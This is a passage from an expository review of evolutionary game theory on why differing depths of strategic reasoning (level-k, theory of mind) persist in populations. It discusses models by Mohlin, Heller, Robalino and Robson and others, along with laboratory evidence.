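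This calculation holds only as long as every reasoner keeps playing B. Suppose a player believes that a share *p* of her opponents choose at random and the rest play B. She expects 8*p*/3 from B and 7*p*/3 + 3(1 − *p*) from C, so B is better only if *p* exceeds 0.9, a ratio of nine random players to one B player. Mohlin's proof puts this switch at three to one, which appears to be an arithmetic slip. The difference matters because at *p* = 15/19 the ratio is 3.75 to one, which is above three but below nine. A player who could see the whole population would therefore play C and earn about 2.5.

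The mixture can still last, because top-level players do not count one another among their opponents. This requires the top level to make up at least seven-twelfths of all reasoners, so that each top-level player sees few enough B players below her. Suppose instead that levels 0 and 1 have settled at 79% and 21%, and a few level-2 players arrive. They see fewer than four random players for each level-1 player, so they play C and spread. If they start at 1%, they reach about 85% of the population, and most play is then at the equilibrium.

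Meanwhile, level 1 has been shrinking faster than level 0, because level 0 plays C a third of the time. Once random players outnumber level-1 players by nine to one, the level-2 players all conclude that B is best and switch to it. They then earn almost nothing against each other, and the random players recover to 15/19 of the population, with level 2 making up nearly all the rest. Mohlin's figure therefore still holds after the correction, but each deeper level that arrives can cause another such episode.

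This is the only result that does not carry over to level-k. In that model, a level-2 player expects to meet only level-1 players, so she always plays C, and every higher level does too. C earns more than random play against every type, so level 0 dies out.

Mohlin also replaces the top level with a player who knows the whole population, including players of her own type. Behaviour then reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, and random players disappear from the three-action game. He doubts that evolution would produce such a player, because it proceeds in small steps and the benefits of the intermediate levels might not outweigh their drawbacks.

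### Mixtures of games

Mohlin infers from the separate games that several levels, most of them low, would survive in a plausible mixture of games, but he does not solve the model for any mixture.

Suppose players use level-k reasoning, and a quarter of their meetings are the Traveler's Dilemma and three-quarters are Hawk-Dove, with payoffs in the same units. Only levels 1 and 2 are present, and *x* is the share of level 2. A level-2 player earns 1 + *x* more than a level-1 player in the Traveler's Dilemma and 1 − 3*x* more in Hawk-Dove. Level 2's average advantage is therefore 1 − 2*x*, so the population settles at half level 1 and half level 2. If the Traveler's Dilemma made up half of all meetings or more, level 2 would take over.

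However, level 3 can invade this balance. A level-3 player plays Dove, as a level-1 player does, but also undercuts level 2 in the Traveler's Dilemma. At the half-and-half mixture, she earns 0.375 more per meeting than a level-1 player, and level 3 eventually replaces level 1. Level 4 can then replace level 2 in the same way. Several levels survive at any time, but the levels that survive get higher over time.

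A cost of reasoning changes this. Suppose each step of reasoning lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 per meeting. Levels 1 and 2 then settle at 60% and 40%. A level-3 player would earn 0.3 more than a level-1 player but lose 0.4 more to reasoning, so she cannot invade and the low levels survive. If each step lowered payoffs by only 0.1, she could invade. Mohlin left costs out of his equations because any figure would be arbitrary, and remarked only that they would favour lower levels. Reasoning certainly has a cost, though, and he notes that the brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest.

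### Levels of learning from the past

Level-k models how people play a game for the first time. Mohlin's 2010 working paper extends it to games that people play repeatedly. It starts from fictitious play, a standard model of learning in which everyone expects the future to resemble the past and best-responds to the average of past play. Players who learn this way are level 1. A level-2 player assumes that the others are level 1 and best-responds to what they will do next, and in general a level-*k* player best-responds *k* times to the average of past play. Mohlin finds that low levels can again survive alongside higher ones, whether evolution runs within a single game or across several. His published article keeps this extension.

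Hawk-Dove suggests why low levels can survive. When everybody is at level 1, everybody plays Hawk if Hawks have been rare, and the fights lower their payoffs. If Hawks have been common, everybody plays Dove. A level-2 player foresees each of these moves and does the opposite, which earns a higher payoff as long as few others do the same.

Suppose levels 1 and 2 are both present and selection is slow compared with play. If level 2 makes up less than a third of the population, play keeps switching between the two patterns, and level 2 earns more in the long run. If it makes up more than a third, level 1 keeps choosing Dove and level 2 keeps choosing Hawk. There are then too many Hawks, so level 2 earns less. The population therefore settles at one-third level 2, as it does without learning. Level 2 gains from outguessing level-1 players only when there are enough of them.

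### When players can change level

Individuals in Mohlin's model keep their level for life, but in *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2022) people change theirs in response to their mistakes. Participants in a market forecast a price that itself depends on the average forecast. Level-0 participants extrapolate from past prices, level-1 participants make the forecast that would be right if everyone else were at level 0, and so on. Over time, participants shift towards the levels that have recently forecast well.

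For example, suppose the price is 30 plus half the average forecast, so that if everyone forecasts 60, everyone is right. If past prices suggest 80, levels 0 to 3 forecast 80, 70, 65 and 62.5. If half the participants are at level 0 and half at level 3, the average forecast is 71.25 and the price is about 65.6. The level-3 forecast is off by 3.1, while a level-2 forecast would have been off by only 0.6. The level-3 participants overestimated how deeply the others would reason, and they would do better at level 2.

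Once the price is close to 60, players at all levels forecast nearly the same number, so they have little reason to change level. High and low levels can then coexist for a long time. Low levels disappear only in the limit, and only if nothing disturbs the market again.

Evans and colleagues tested this in a laboratory market. They gave participants the exact equations for supply and demand, paid them for accurate forecasts, and announced changes to the market at irregular intervals. At these announcements, 50% to 70% of participants, depending on the measure, made forecasts that fitted levels 0 to 3 or were close to the equilibrium. Some participants who had reasoned deeply made large errors after an announcement and then moved to a lower level. This is evidence that deep reasoning can be a disadvantage when others reason less deeply, although it comes from people revising their forecasting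 habits, not from a population inheriting them.

### Does the mixture of levels affect where play ends up?

Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, take players' levels as given and study how play changes over a very long time. In each period, some players revise their action. A level-1 player best-responds to the others' current actions, and a level-2 player best-responds to the others' level-1 responses. Players occasionally make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

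The levels matter a good deal in the short run. Suppose Alice and Bob want to use the same technology, but she uses A and he uses B. If both are at level 2, each expects the other to switch, so neither does, and they remain mismatched until one makes a mistake. If Alice is at level 1 and Bob at level 2, she switches to B, he stays, and they match.

In the long run, players' levels stop mattering in a large class of games. If a game has what Nax and Newton call a generalized risk-dominant outcome, players spend most of their time there whatever their levels, even if those levels differ between players or change at random. In a two-player game like the Stag Hunt, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Level 1 players choose it because they expect level 0 players to choose that way. The hare hunters in Mohlin's model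 therefore make the same choice as the long-run players in Nax and Newton's. Completely random players are an exception, because they can make several outcomes stable in the long run.

*Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play* (Khan and Peeters, 2012) reports a different result for two populations that bargain with each other, where each player sees only a sample of past play. A player with a small sample reacts strongly to a few odd demands from the other side, so if everyone is at level 1, the population with smaller samples gets a smaller share. A level-2 player instead samples her own population's past play to predict how her opponent will respond to it. Adding a few such players to the weaker population equalizes bargaining power. Adding players at level 3 or above changes nothing further, and adding level-2 players to the stronger population has no effect.

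In other games, reacting strongly is an advantage, and deeper reasoning can then leave both the deeper player and her whole population worse off. Khan and Peeters keep the levels fixed, so they do not show that selection would remove the deeper players, but their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that deeper reasoning is always worth having.

### How deep people actually reason

The best-known evidence on human levels comes from an experiment that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995. Her subjects played the number-guessing contest, in which the target is a fixed fraction of the average guess. If the fraction is two-thirds, a level-1 player guesses 33, which is two-thirds of 50, and a level-2 player guesses 22. Most subjects fitted one of these two levels, and few guessed 0. Mohlin gives a similar estimate of human levels, citing later experiments by Miguel Costa-Gomes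 and Vincent Crawford (2006).

Guesses in Nagel's experiment fell when her subjects played again. Nax and Newton cite her as evidence that people reason at higher levels over time. Khan and Peeters see no sign of this in her data, and suggest that people kept reasoning at the same level but started from the previous round's average instead of 50. A second-round guess of 15 could come from a level-3 subject starting from 50 or a level-1 subject starting from 22.

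A more basic objection is that such studies underestimate depth. Ohtsubo and Rapoport argued in 2006 that the studies cannot distinguish people who reason only a few steps from people who reason further but have trouble computing best responses. In the Traveler's Dilemma, for example, even the level-1 claim of 196 takes some algebra. The most common depth in Ohtsubo and Rapoport's own experiment was four steps, though people still differed and stopped after some number of steps. Khan and Peeters suggest that someone may also stop at two steps because she believes others stop at one, in which case her level would measure her belief about others and not her own limit.

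If these objections are right, the typical person reasons more deeply than level 1 or 2, and Mohlin has less to explain about why evolution stopped so early. He would still have to explain why people differ. Hawk-Dove offers an explanation, because players in that game do better when they think differently from most others. Mohlin cites the psychologist Lars Penke and colleagues, who hold that variation in specialised abilities usually comes from this kind of selection, where a trait does better when it is rare.

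Beyond this, the laboratory figures are a poor test of his model. Hawk-Dove allows many distributions, and the three-action game leaves 79% of the population at level 0, which does not resemble real people. Which distribution selection produces depends on how often our ancestors met each kind of game and how much an extra step of reasoning reduced their fitness, and nobody has measured either. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) gets closer to data with a different approach. In the pot-passing game, where reasoning errors limit depth, an optimistic bias evolved along with the errors and brought the simulated players' behaviour close to the average observed in experiments.

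## When others can see how deeply a player reasons

The models so far treat every opponent as a random draw from the population. In real life, people often play against someone they know, and they may have a fair idea of how that person thinks. They can then adapt to that person's limits, which sometimes helps the limited player. For example, an optimizer gives way to a dumb Hawk because the Hawk can only fight. The Hawk's benefit is called a commitment advantage, and the economist Thomas Schelling described the value of such commitments in 1960.

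### The Traveler's Dilemma with visible levels

Mohlin also studies players who recognise the level of anyone below them and best-respond to what that person will do. They cannot identify anyone above them, so against those players they act on the same beliefs as before. Two players at the same level recognise each other as equals, and Mohlin assumes they play the Nash equilibrium.

Suppose claims run from 0 to 7, with a bonus and penalty of 1.6, and everyone in the population is at level 1, 2 or 3. A level-1 player claims 4 against higher levels, as she did with a bonus of 1.5, and level-2 and level-3 players undercut her with a claim of 3. A level-2 player also claims 3 against a level-3 player, who undercuts her with 2. Equals claim 0. The payoffs to the row player are:

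| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Level 2 | 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Level 3 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

If everyone is at level 3, they all earn 0. A level-1 newcomer earns 1.4 even though the level-3 players undercut her, because they recognise her level and claim 3 instead of 0. But level 1 cannot take over the population, because a level-2 or level-3 player earns 4.6 against a level-1 player.

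Levels 2 and 3 earn the same from level 1, so they are in balance when level 3 is nine times as common as level 2. All three levels earn the same when about 18% of the population is at level 1, 8% at level 2 and 73% at level 3, and selection leads to this mix from any starting point that includes all three. (Mohlin's draft uses a bonus of 1.5 and gives 24%, 13% and 64%, but the payoffs in its own proof imply 19%, 10% and 71%.)

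Everyone then earns about 1.1. Mohlin sees this as a possible route to cooperation, since equilibrium play would earn them nothing. But level-k players ended up earning 2 each when levels were hidden, so visible levels let the simpler players survive here but don't make the population better off. The loss comes from assuming that players of the same level play the equilibrium against each other, although Mohlin reports similar results for two other assumptions about how they play.

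Level 0 survives in this small game, although Mohlin also argues that it dies out. Every reasoner recognises a random player and claims 4 against her, so she earns 2.95 on average. If level 0 is present, it grows to about 82% of the population. Mohlin's proof relies on reasoners averaging at least 8.6, but nobody can earn more than 7.6 in this game. With claims up to 200 and three levels of reasoners, random players die out, because the reasoners earn nearly 200 whenever they meet someone at a different level.

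In Hawk-Dove, level 2 has the commitment advantage. Under level-k, a level-2 player always plays Hawk against opponents whose level she cannot identify. Level-1 players play Dove against her because they expect her to choose between Hawk and Dove with equal probability, and level-3 players play Dove because they know she will play Hawk. She earns 2 from both, so among these three levels, level 2 takes over. Mohlin instead finds that all levels above 0 become equally common, but he first simplifies the payoffs by subtracting a constant whenever the opponent plays Dove. This does not affect the comparison between levels when they are hidden. When they are visible, a player's own level affects whether her opponent plays Dove, so the subtraction changes which level does best.

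### Looking one step or three steps ahead

Mohlin's players see every lower level with certainty. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) lets players see each other's limits only some of the time, where a player's limit is how far ahead they look in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players earn *A* each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *A* + 1 and the other player earns 0. The game has no fixed length, but a player with foresight *k* learns when it will end once *k* rounds remain. At the start, each player sees the other's foresight with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing about it.

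Heller finds a stable population in which some players look one step ahead and the others look three. All of them cooperate in the first round. After that, until they know when the game will end, they follow a rule called Pavlov, which means they defect only if the two players acted differently in the previous round. One-step players defect in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they see that the opponent is also a three-step player.

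Suppose *A* is 5, *p* is one-half and foresight is free. Everyone defects in the last round, so only the previous two rounds matter.

- Two one-step players cooperate in both rounds and earn 10 each.
- When a one-step player meets a three-step player, they both cooperate and then the three-step player defects. The one-step player earns 5 and the three-step player earns 11.
- Two three-step players earn 6 each if neither has seen the other's foresight and 2 each if both have. If only one has, she earns 7 and the other earns 1. The average is 4.

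A three-step player therefore earns more from one-step players than they earn from each other, but one-step players do better against three-step players than three-step players do against their own kind. If a share *z* of the population looks three steps ahead, one-step players average 10 − 5*z* and three-step players average 11 − 7*z*. The two are equal when *z* is one-half. In general, the share of three-step players is

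(1 − *c*) / (*p* (*A* − 1))

where *c* is the cost of looking three steps ahead.

One-step players survive because a three-step player who recognises one has no reason to defect with three rounds left. Defecting then would earn her 6 and then 1, because the other player would retaliate, whereas waiting a round earns her 5 and then 6. Two-step players lack this protection, because a three-step player who recognises a two-step player does defect with three rounds left, when the two-step player does not yet know that the end is near. In the example, a two-step player would average 7.25, while the residents average 7.5.

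The mix is stable if *p* lies between *A*(1 − *c*)/(*A* − 1)² and (*A* − 1)/*A*, *c* is below 1/*A*, and the game is likely to be long. In the example, *p* must be between 31% and 80%. If *p* is too low, opponents rarely notice that a player looks only one step ahead, so one-step players become rare and three-step players have reason to defect earlier even against strangers. If *p* is too high, a player with longer foresight expects that her opponent has recognised her and will defect early, so she defects even earlier, which leads to an arms race in foresight.

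Heller shows that when *A* is above 3 and longer foresight carries only a small payoff penalty, this is essentially the only stable population whose members cooperate early in the game for as long as nobody has defected. A population of one-step players who always defect is also stable, but only against very small groups of newcomers. If *A* is 5 and games last about 100 rounds on average, newcomers who play Pavlov do better than the defectors once they make up more than about 0.25% of the population.

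### Pretending to be simple

If players do better when others can see that they reason less deeply, deep reasoners have an incentive to hide their depth. Suppose that in the Traveler's Dilemma mix above, a level-3 player can pass for level 1. Players at levels 2 and 3 expect her to claim 4, so they claim 3, and she claims 2 and earns 3.6 against them. Real level-1 players also believe she is level 1, and she earns 0 against them. She averages 2.9, compared with the residents' 1.1, so players like her would spread.

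Mohlin defends the assumption that levels are visible by arguing that a sophisticated theory of mind is, by definition, the ability to detect how others think. This is a good reason to expect deep players to detect how shallow ones think, but it does not rule out one deep player fooling another.

In Heller's model, if players can freely display any level of foresight, everyone defects in every round. If the residents cooperated at all, a newcomer with long foresight could display the same foresight as a resident, play as the residents do until the last point at which they cooperate, and defect from then on. She would earn more than they do, so no cooperation can last.

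Cooperation can survive if deception takes effort. In an extension of the model, each player chooses what foresight to display and how much effort to spend on hiding her own foresight and detecting the other's. In the stable population, one-step players make no effort, while three-step players spend effort on looking like one-step players and on seeing through others who do the same. This requires that the chance of detection stays within the range given above and that extra effort stops being worthwhile before it uses up the gain from looking further ahead. If *A* is 5 and foresight is free, that gain is 0.2 points over the whole game.

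### Paying to look and paying to show

Even without deception, visibility can break down if looking costs something. Suppose an investor has 10 and can either keep it or give it to a trustee, which doubles it to 20. A reliable trustee returns 12 and pays 1 to make her reliability visible, leaving her with 7. An opportunist keeps all 20 and shows no sign of reliability. An investor can pay 0.5 to look, and then invests only with trustees she can see are reliable.

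If every investor looks and every trustee is visibly reliable, an investor who trusts blindly saves 0.5 and earns more than the others, so blind investors spread. Once they make up more than 35% of investors, opportunists average more than 7 and spread as well. Once more than 5% of trustees are opportunists, looking is worth the 0.5, and investors who look become more common again. Opportunists then do worse and become less common, until investors again earn more by trusting blindly.

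Under the replicator dynamics, the shares circle indefinitely around the point where 35% of investors are blind and 5% of trustees are opportunists. But a population in which no investor looks or invests and every trustee is an opportunist is stable. A trustee who gave up some of her payoff to show her reliability would gain nothing, because no investor would be looking.

*Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports similar cycles in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players can signal that they are cooperative. In this game, cooperation persists in a population with varied preferences, signals and behaviour.

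### Deceiving others about one's preferences

Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) models how the ability to deceive evolves together with players' preferences. Each player inherits a cognitive level and a set of preferences, and higher levels reduce fitness more. Players act on their preferences, but selection depends on their actual payoffs, so a player who dislikes cheating may refuse a profitable defection.

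When players at different levels meet, the higher one may deceive the lower one. If she succeeds, she knows the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, or if the two are at the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games, a population can be stable only if every pair of players maximises the sum of their payoffs, which they call efficient play. One might have expected a stable population of deceivers and victims, since deep players seem to have every advantage in this model. The proof uses the secret handshake argument, which the economist Arthur Robson introduced in 1990.

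Suppose everyone hunts hares in the Stag Hunt and earns 3. A few newcomers arrive who hunt hares with the residents but recognise each other and hunt stags together. They earn 3 from the residents and 4 from each other, so they spread. Similar newcomers can invade any cognitive level whose members play inefficiently among themselves. For the population to be stable, different types of player must also play efficiently with each other. Otherwise, players would on average earn more with their own type than with other types, and a type that became slightly more common would keep growing.

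Once everyone plays efficiently, a higher cognitive level lowers a player's payoff and brings no benefit, so everyone in a stable population is at the lowest level. The remaining threat is a newcomer who uses a higher level to deceive the others. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used for Stahl's players, mutual cooperation is efficient, but a successful deceiver earns 5 instead of 3 by defecting. If she succeeds half the time, she gains 1 on average, so cooperation is stable if her higher level lowers her payoff by more than 1 and unstable if it lowers it by less.

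In general, efficient play is stable if the game has an action that punishes deviators and the gain from deviating is small enough. For every higher level of reasoning, the gain must be smaller than the payoff a player loses by reasoning at that level, divided by the chance of deceiving a player at the lowest level. If this ratio is smaller than the gain for any higher level, no population is stable. Efficient play that is a Nash equilibrium is stable even when the ratio is very small, because deviating from it gains nothing.

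Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so every outcome is equally efficient. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population for it in which several cognitive levels coexist. For example, suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1, a higher-level player always beats a lower-level one, and each extra level lowers a player's payoff by 0.4. Levels 1 to 5 can then coexist at 20% each, and all five average −0.8. Level-1 players lose to the 80% of the population above them, while level-5 players beat the 80% below them but lose 1.6 for their level. A level-6 player would win almost every time but average about −1. If everyone were at level 1, they would all average 0 instead of −0.8.

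The efficiency result depends heavily on players at the same level being able to see each other's preferences. An earlier draft, *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015), also considers the case where they cannot. Newcomers who would hunt stags together then cannot recognise each other, so any equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching can be stable, even an inefficient one. This is true even though a player could still give up some fitness to reach a higher level and see the preferences of everyone below her.

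## The value of understanding others when games keep changing

In Heller and Mohlin's model, players often see each other's preferences directly. Elsewhere, a player usually has to infer others' preferences from their behaviour. Robalino and Robson (2016) argue in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* that selection favours this ability when players keep meeting new games. Stahl found that in a fixed game, a player born with the right habit does as well as a smart one. Nobody can be born with a tested habit for a game that has never come up before, but a player may already know what her opponent likes.

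### A fixed game with changing outcomes

In the simplest version of the model, Ann chooses Left or Right, and Ben then picks one of two outcomes on that side. Each outcome gives both of them a payoff, and Ann knows her own payoffs but not Ben's. Suppose the outcomes on the left give her 4 and 1, and those on the right give her 3 and 2. If Ben prefers the outcome that gives her 4 to the one that gives her 1, she should choose Left. Otherwise she should choose Right.

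Ann's and Ben's roles each have a large population whose members share the same preferences, and players from the two populations are paired at random each round. The order of moves never changes, but the outcomes at the game's four endings are drawn at random each round from a common set, and new outcomes are occasionally added to that set. Players can see all past games and choices.

A naive player treats every game as a separate problem. If a game is new to her, she follows a fixed rule based only on her own payoffs, such as choosing the side with the higher average payoff. If she has met the game before, Robalino and Robson place no limit on how cleverly she plays it, which makes their result stronger.

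A sophisticated player learns Ben's preferences by remembering which outcomes players in his role choose over others. When a new game combines pairs of outcomes that she has already seen Ben choose between, she can predict his choice after each of her possible moves and make the move that is better for her. This gives the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, which one finds by working backwards from the last move. Robalino and Robson call this ability "theory of preferences" and regard it as one part of theory of mind.

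### Counting pairs and counting games

The sophisticated player has much less to learn. With 10 outcomes in the stock, there are 45 pairs for Ben to choose between, but 10,000 ways to fill the four ends of the game. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs and 100 million games.

Whether a player can keep up also depends on how many rounds are played before the next outcome arrives. Robalino and Robson set this number at *Z*^α when the stock contains *Z* outcomes, so a low α means that new outcomes arrive quickly. The table shows the totals for a stock that grows from four outcomes to 100, counted up to just before the next outcome arrives.

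| α | Total rounds | Rounds per pair | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 622 | 0.13 | 0.000006 |
| 2 | 338,336 | 68 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 2.05 billion | 414,000 | 20 |

When α is 0.5, even the sophisticated player cannot learn Ben's preferences fast enough. When α is 2, the sophisticated player has had plenty of time to learn them, while the naive player has met at most one game in 300. When α is 4, the average game has come up about 20 times, so the naive player knows most of the games.

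In general, the total number of rounds grows in proportion to *Z*^(α+1), the number of pairs to *Z*², and the number of games to *Z*⁴. As the stock grows, nearly all pairs become familiar if α is above 1, and nearly all games remain unfamiliar if α is below 3. If each player has *A* actions instead of two, the upper limit of 3 becomes *A*² − 1. Robalino and Robson prove that when α is between these limits, players who learn others' preferences and respond with the equilibrium action take over every role except that of the last mover, who does not need to predict anyone.

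Above the upper limit, naive players may do just as well. Below the lower limit, neither type knows enough, and the outcome depends on how each guesses. The lower limit might fall as far as 0 if sophisticated players also assumed that Ben's preferences are consistent, meaning that he prefers *x* to *z* whenever he prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*.

The growing stock of outcomes makes the proof easier, but the advantage of understanding others comes from novelty. Robalino and Robson expect a similar result if an old outcome disappears whenever a new one arrives.

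### Why a small cost does not overturn the result

Suppose Ann's four payoffs in each new game are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in random order, and Ben's preferences are unrelated to hers. Three arrangements are equally likely:

- One side offers 4 and 3. Both types of player choose it and average 3.5.
- One side offers 4 and 2, and the other offers 3 and 1. The best naive choice is the first side, which is right three-quarters of the time and earns 3 on average. A player who can predict Ben averages 3.25.
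- One side offers 4 and 1, and the other offers 3 and 2. A naive player is right half the time whichever side she chooses, and averages 2.5. A player who can predict Ben again averages 3.25.

Overall, the best naive player earns 3 per game and the sophisticated player earns 3⅓. If sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per game, she still earns over 0.2 more than the best naive player, and this advantage lasts because new games keep appearing. In Stahl's fixed Prisoner's Dilemma, however, even the smallest such reduction eventually eliminates the smart players.

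Robalino and Robson prove that their result holds for any sufficiently small cost per game. In this example, a cost above one-third would reverse it. They also point out that memory may favour the sophisticated player, since she remembers choices between pairs of outcomes, while a naive player has to remember whole games.

### How much sophistication selection favours

The model favours players who attribute preferences to others and act on them. This is more sophisticated than acting from habit, but it does not lead to ever deeper reasoning.

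A player needs more steps of reasoning when more moves remain in the game. Suppose Ann moves first, Ben second and Carol third. Ben may pass up a branch that contains an outcome he loves because he knows Carol would not choose it. Ann therefore has to learn Carol's preferences first and use them to interpret Ben's choices. Once a player can predict every later move, further reasoning cannot improve her choice.

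The model also rules out one possible use for deeper reasoning. A player in Ben's role might want to choose against his own preferences to mislead the players in Ann's role. But in a large population, he would bear the whole loss, while everyone in his role would share any benefit. If a single Ben and a single Ann met repeatedly, misleading her might benefit him overall.

Robalino and Robson require only that a sophisticated player act as if she had worked out the others' preferences. They make no claim about what goes on in her mind, and a mechanical procedure that recorded the others' choices would do equally well.

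### Do people learn what others want?

In *Applying "Theory of Mind"*, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) tested this ability in the laboratory. They first worked out how many example games a player needs when the stock of outcomes is fixed. If that stock is twice as large, a naive player needs about 16 times as many examples, a player who learns Ben's choices pair by pair needs four times as many, and a player who also assumes that Ben's preferences are consistent needs twice as many.

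They then had 174 students at Simon Fraser University play the two-move game for 90 rounds, in 20 sessions. Half always moved first and half always moved second, with a new random partner each round. The seven outcomes make 105 different games if one ignores mirror images. Students saw only their own payoffs, but they knew that each of these always went with the same payoff for the other player. After each round, they saw their partner's choice and a summary of what every pair in the session had done.

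Because many of these games are easy, Kimbrough and colleagues removed the easier ones in two steps. After 15 rounds, they removed the games in which one side was clearly better for the first mover. After 30 rounds, they also removed those in which the side with the higher average payoff was the right choice. In the last 60 rounds, when the side with the higher average payoff was the wrong choice, first movers still chose correctly 48% of the time.

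First movers improved by about 0.2 percentage points per round. To find out why, Kimbrough and colleagues compared games according to what a first mover could have learned from her own previous partners. She was about 9 points more likely to choose correctly in a new game if their choices had already shown her the answer. The gain was about 5 points if she could work out the answer only by assuming that second movers' preferences were consistent, but this estimate was only marginally significant. Having seen the same game before also added 5 points.

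This is evidence that people use what they know about others' preferences in new games, but far less thoroughly than the model's sophisticated players, who would always choose correctly once they had the information. First movers also seemed to ignore the summaries of what other pairs did. When the analysis included everything that had happened in the session, none of the three effects was statistically significant. An earlier draft, *The Evolution of “Theory of Mind”* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2014), reported that students learned their opponents' preferences but found no significant evidence that they learned specific games, whereas the later analysis found some of both.

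The students also completed the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire on which people who report more autistic traits score higher. As far as the experimenters knew, none of them had an autism diagnosis. Kimbrough and colleagues compared students near the bottom of the range (a score of 13.5) with students near the top (26). The table shows how many percentage points each kind of experience added to a first mover's chance of choosing correctly.

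| Experience | Score of 13.5 | Score of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Same game before | 12 | 1 |
| New game, answer revealed directly | 11 | 8 |
| New game, answer requires consistent preferences | 13 | −6 |

The differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant, but the one in the second row is not. Kimbrough and colleagues conclude that what they measure is related to theory of mind as psychologists understand it. The third row supports this, but the other two make the evidence less clear. In the first row, even a naive player can learn from meeting the same game twice. The second row is the most direct test of learning others' preferences, and it shows no reliable link with the questionnaire.

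### Tit-for-tat when the payoffs change

Qi and Vul (2020) make a similar case with a simulated tournament in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*. One of their seven players is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It is famously successful in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The other six combine two ways of reasoning with three attitudes: selfish, generous (valuing the opponent's payoff as much as their own) and spiteful (wanting the opponent's payoff to be low). Three expect their opponent to choose at random, which makes them level-1 players who sometimes make mistakes. The other three assume their opponent is one of these level-1 players and use its past choices to estimate how much it cares about others' payoffs, which makes them level-2 players who learn. Qi and Vul call these levels 0 and 1.

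Each pair of players met for 100 games, and Qi and Vul used the average payoffs to simulate selection from equal starting shares.

| Games in the tournament | Result of selection |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemmas with varying payoffs | Tit-for-tat takes over |
| All kinds of symmetric games | About 70% selfish level-1, 30% selfish level-2 |
| All kinds of games, including asymmetric ones | Selfish level-2 takes over |

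Tit-for-tat fails because copying an action makes little sense when the action's consequences have changed. In the most varied set of games, tit-for-tat earns no more than a player who chooses at random.

This opponent is rather easy to beat, since it ignores the payoffs of the game it is playing. The level-1 player is harder to beat, because it can work out a reasonable action in any game without learning anything about its opponent. It does better than the level-2 player in many symmetric games, partly because level-2 players wrongly treat each other as level 1. Qi and Vul acknowledge that a fuller analysis would try other starting shares.

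They also criticise Robalino and Robson's sophisticated player because it has to learn what Ben thinks of each new outcome separately, so it cannot adapt to an entirely new game at once. Their own level-2 player can, because it has to learn only one number about its opponent. But unlike Ann, it can also see the opponent's payoffs in every game.

### Inheriting rules for new games

As Stahl foresaw, varied games would stop favouring smart players if simple players could inherit a habit for each game. Simple players could instead inherit a single rule that sorts games into classes and assigns an action to each class, such as "give way in anything that looks like a fight over food". If the rule also works for new games, smart players lose their advantage.

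Robalino and Robson concede part of this. For any sequence of games, some naive rule would have made the right choice every time. But nobody can know in advance which one, and a population contains only a limited number of them. Even in the laboratory experiment, 70 of the 105 games have no obviously better side, so there are 2⁷⁰ possible sets of habits, or more than a billion trillion. In their 2014 draft, Kimbrough and colleagues say that if all such habits were present, a lucky naive type would be unbeatable and would outcompete sophisticated players if sophistication had a cost. They consider this implausible.

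However, if the same games recur over many generations, selection can improve habits one game at a time, so not every set of habits has to be present from the start. Sorting games into classes makes this faster, because one habit then covers many games.

Sorting works only if the same action is best throughout a class. This fails for Ann's game with 4 and 1 on the left and 3 and 2 on the right, because her best choice depends on what Ben likes, which she can't infer from her own payoffs. No rule based on her payoffs alone can do better than 75% on average in the example above. She could inherit knowledge of which outcomes Ben likes, but not for outcomes her ancestors never encountered.

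An inherited rule could do better if players can see each other's payoffs. *Evolutionary stable solution concepts for initial play* describes a way to evolve computer programs that take information about any two-player game and return an action. But a program that used the other player's payoffs to predict their choice, and then responded to it, would be reasoning about the other player. Kimbrough and colleagues admit that their line between naive and sophisticated players is somewhat arbitrary.

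Kimbrough and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, in which players faced games drawn at random from a fixed set. Play reached the equilibrium when the set was small or players had extensive information about past play. Otherwise, it could settle elsewhere, and players carried habits from one game into others.

Stahl's conclusion therefore holds when the same games, or classes of games with the same right answer, recur for long enough. Players who follow habits can then do as well as players who reason, and better if reasoning uses any extra resources. Robalino and Robson's conclusion holds when new outcomes arrive too quickly for players to learn each game, but slowly enough for them to learn what others want. It also requires other players' preferences to be fairly stable and their choices to be visible.

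Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a similar explanation for why animals have preferences. Animals cannot inherit the right response to every local condition, so they do better if they inherit goals and work out how to achieve them. Robalino and Robson suggest that moving from the trees to the savannah exposed our ancestors to more novelty, which would have favoured intelligence. They do not estimate how quickly new situations arose, so it is unclear whether the rate was within the range where their result holds.

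## Returns to second and third orders of theory of mind

The players in Robalino and Robson's model learn what others want by watching a whole population. Someone who meets the same opponent many times can also learn how that opponent thinks. A level-k player never does this, so a level-2 claimant in the Traveler's Dilemma keeps expecting a claim of 196 however often the other traveller claims 2. Two research groups have simulated players who revise their view of an opponent after every round. A third has studied players who cannot revise their view but make mistakes as they reason.

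### Learning how an opponent learns

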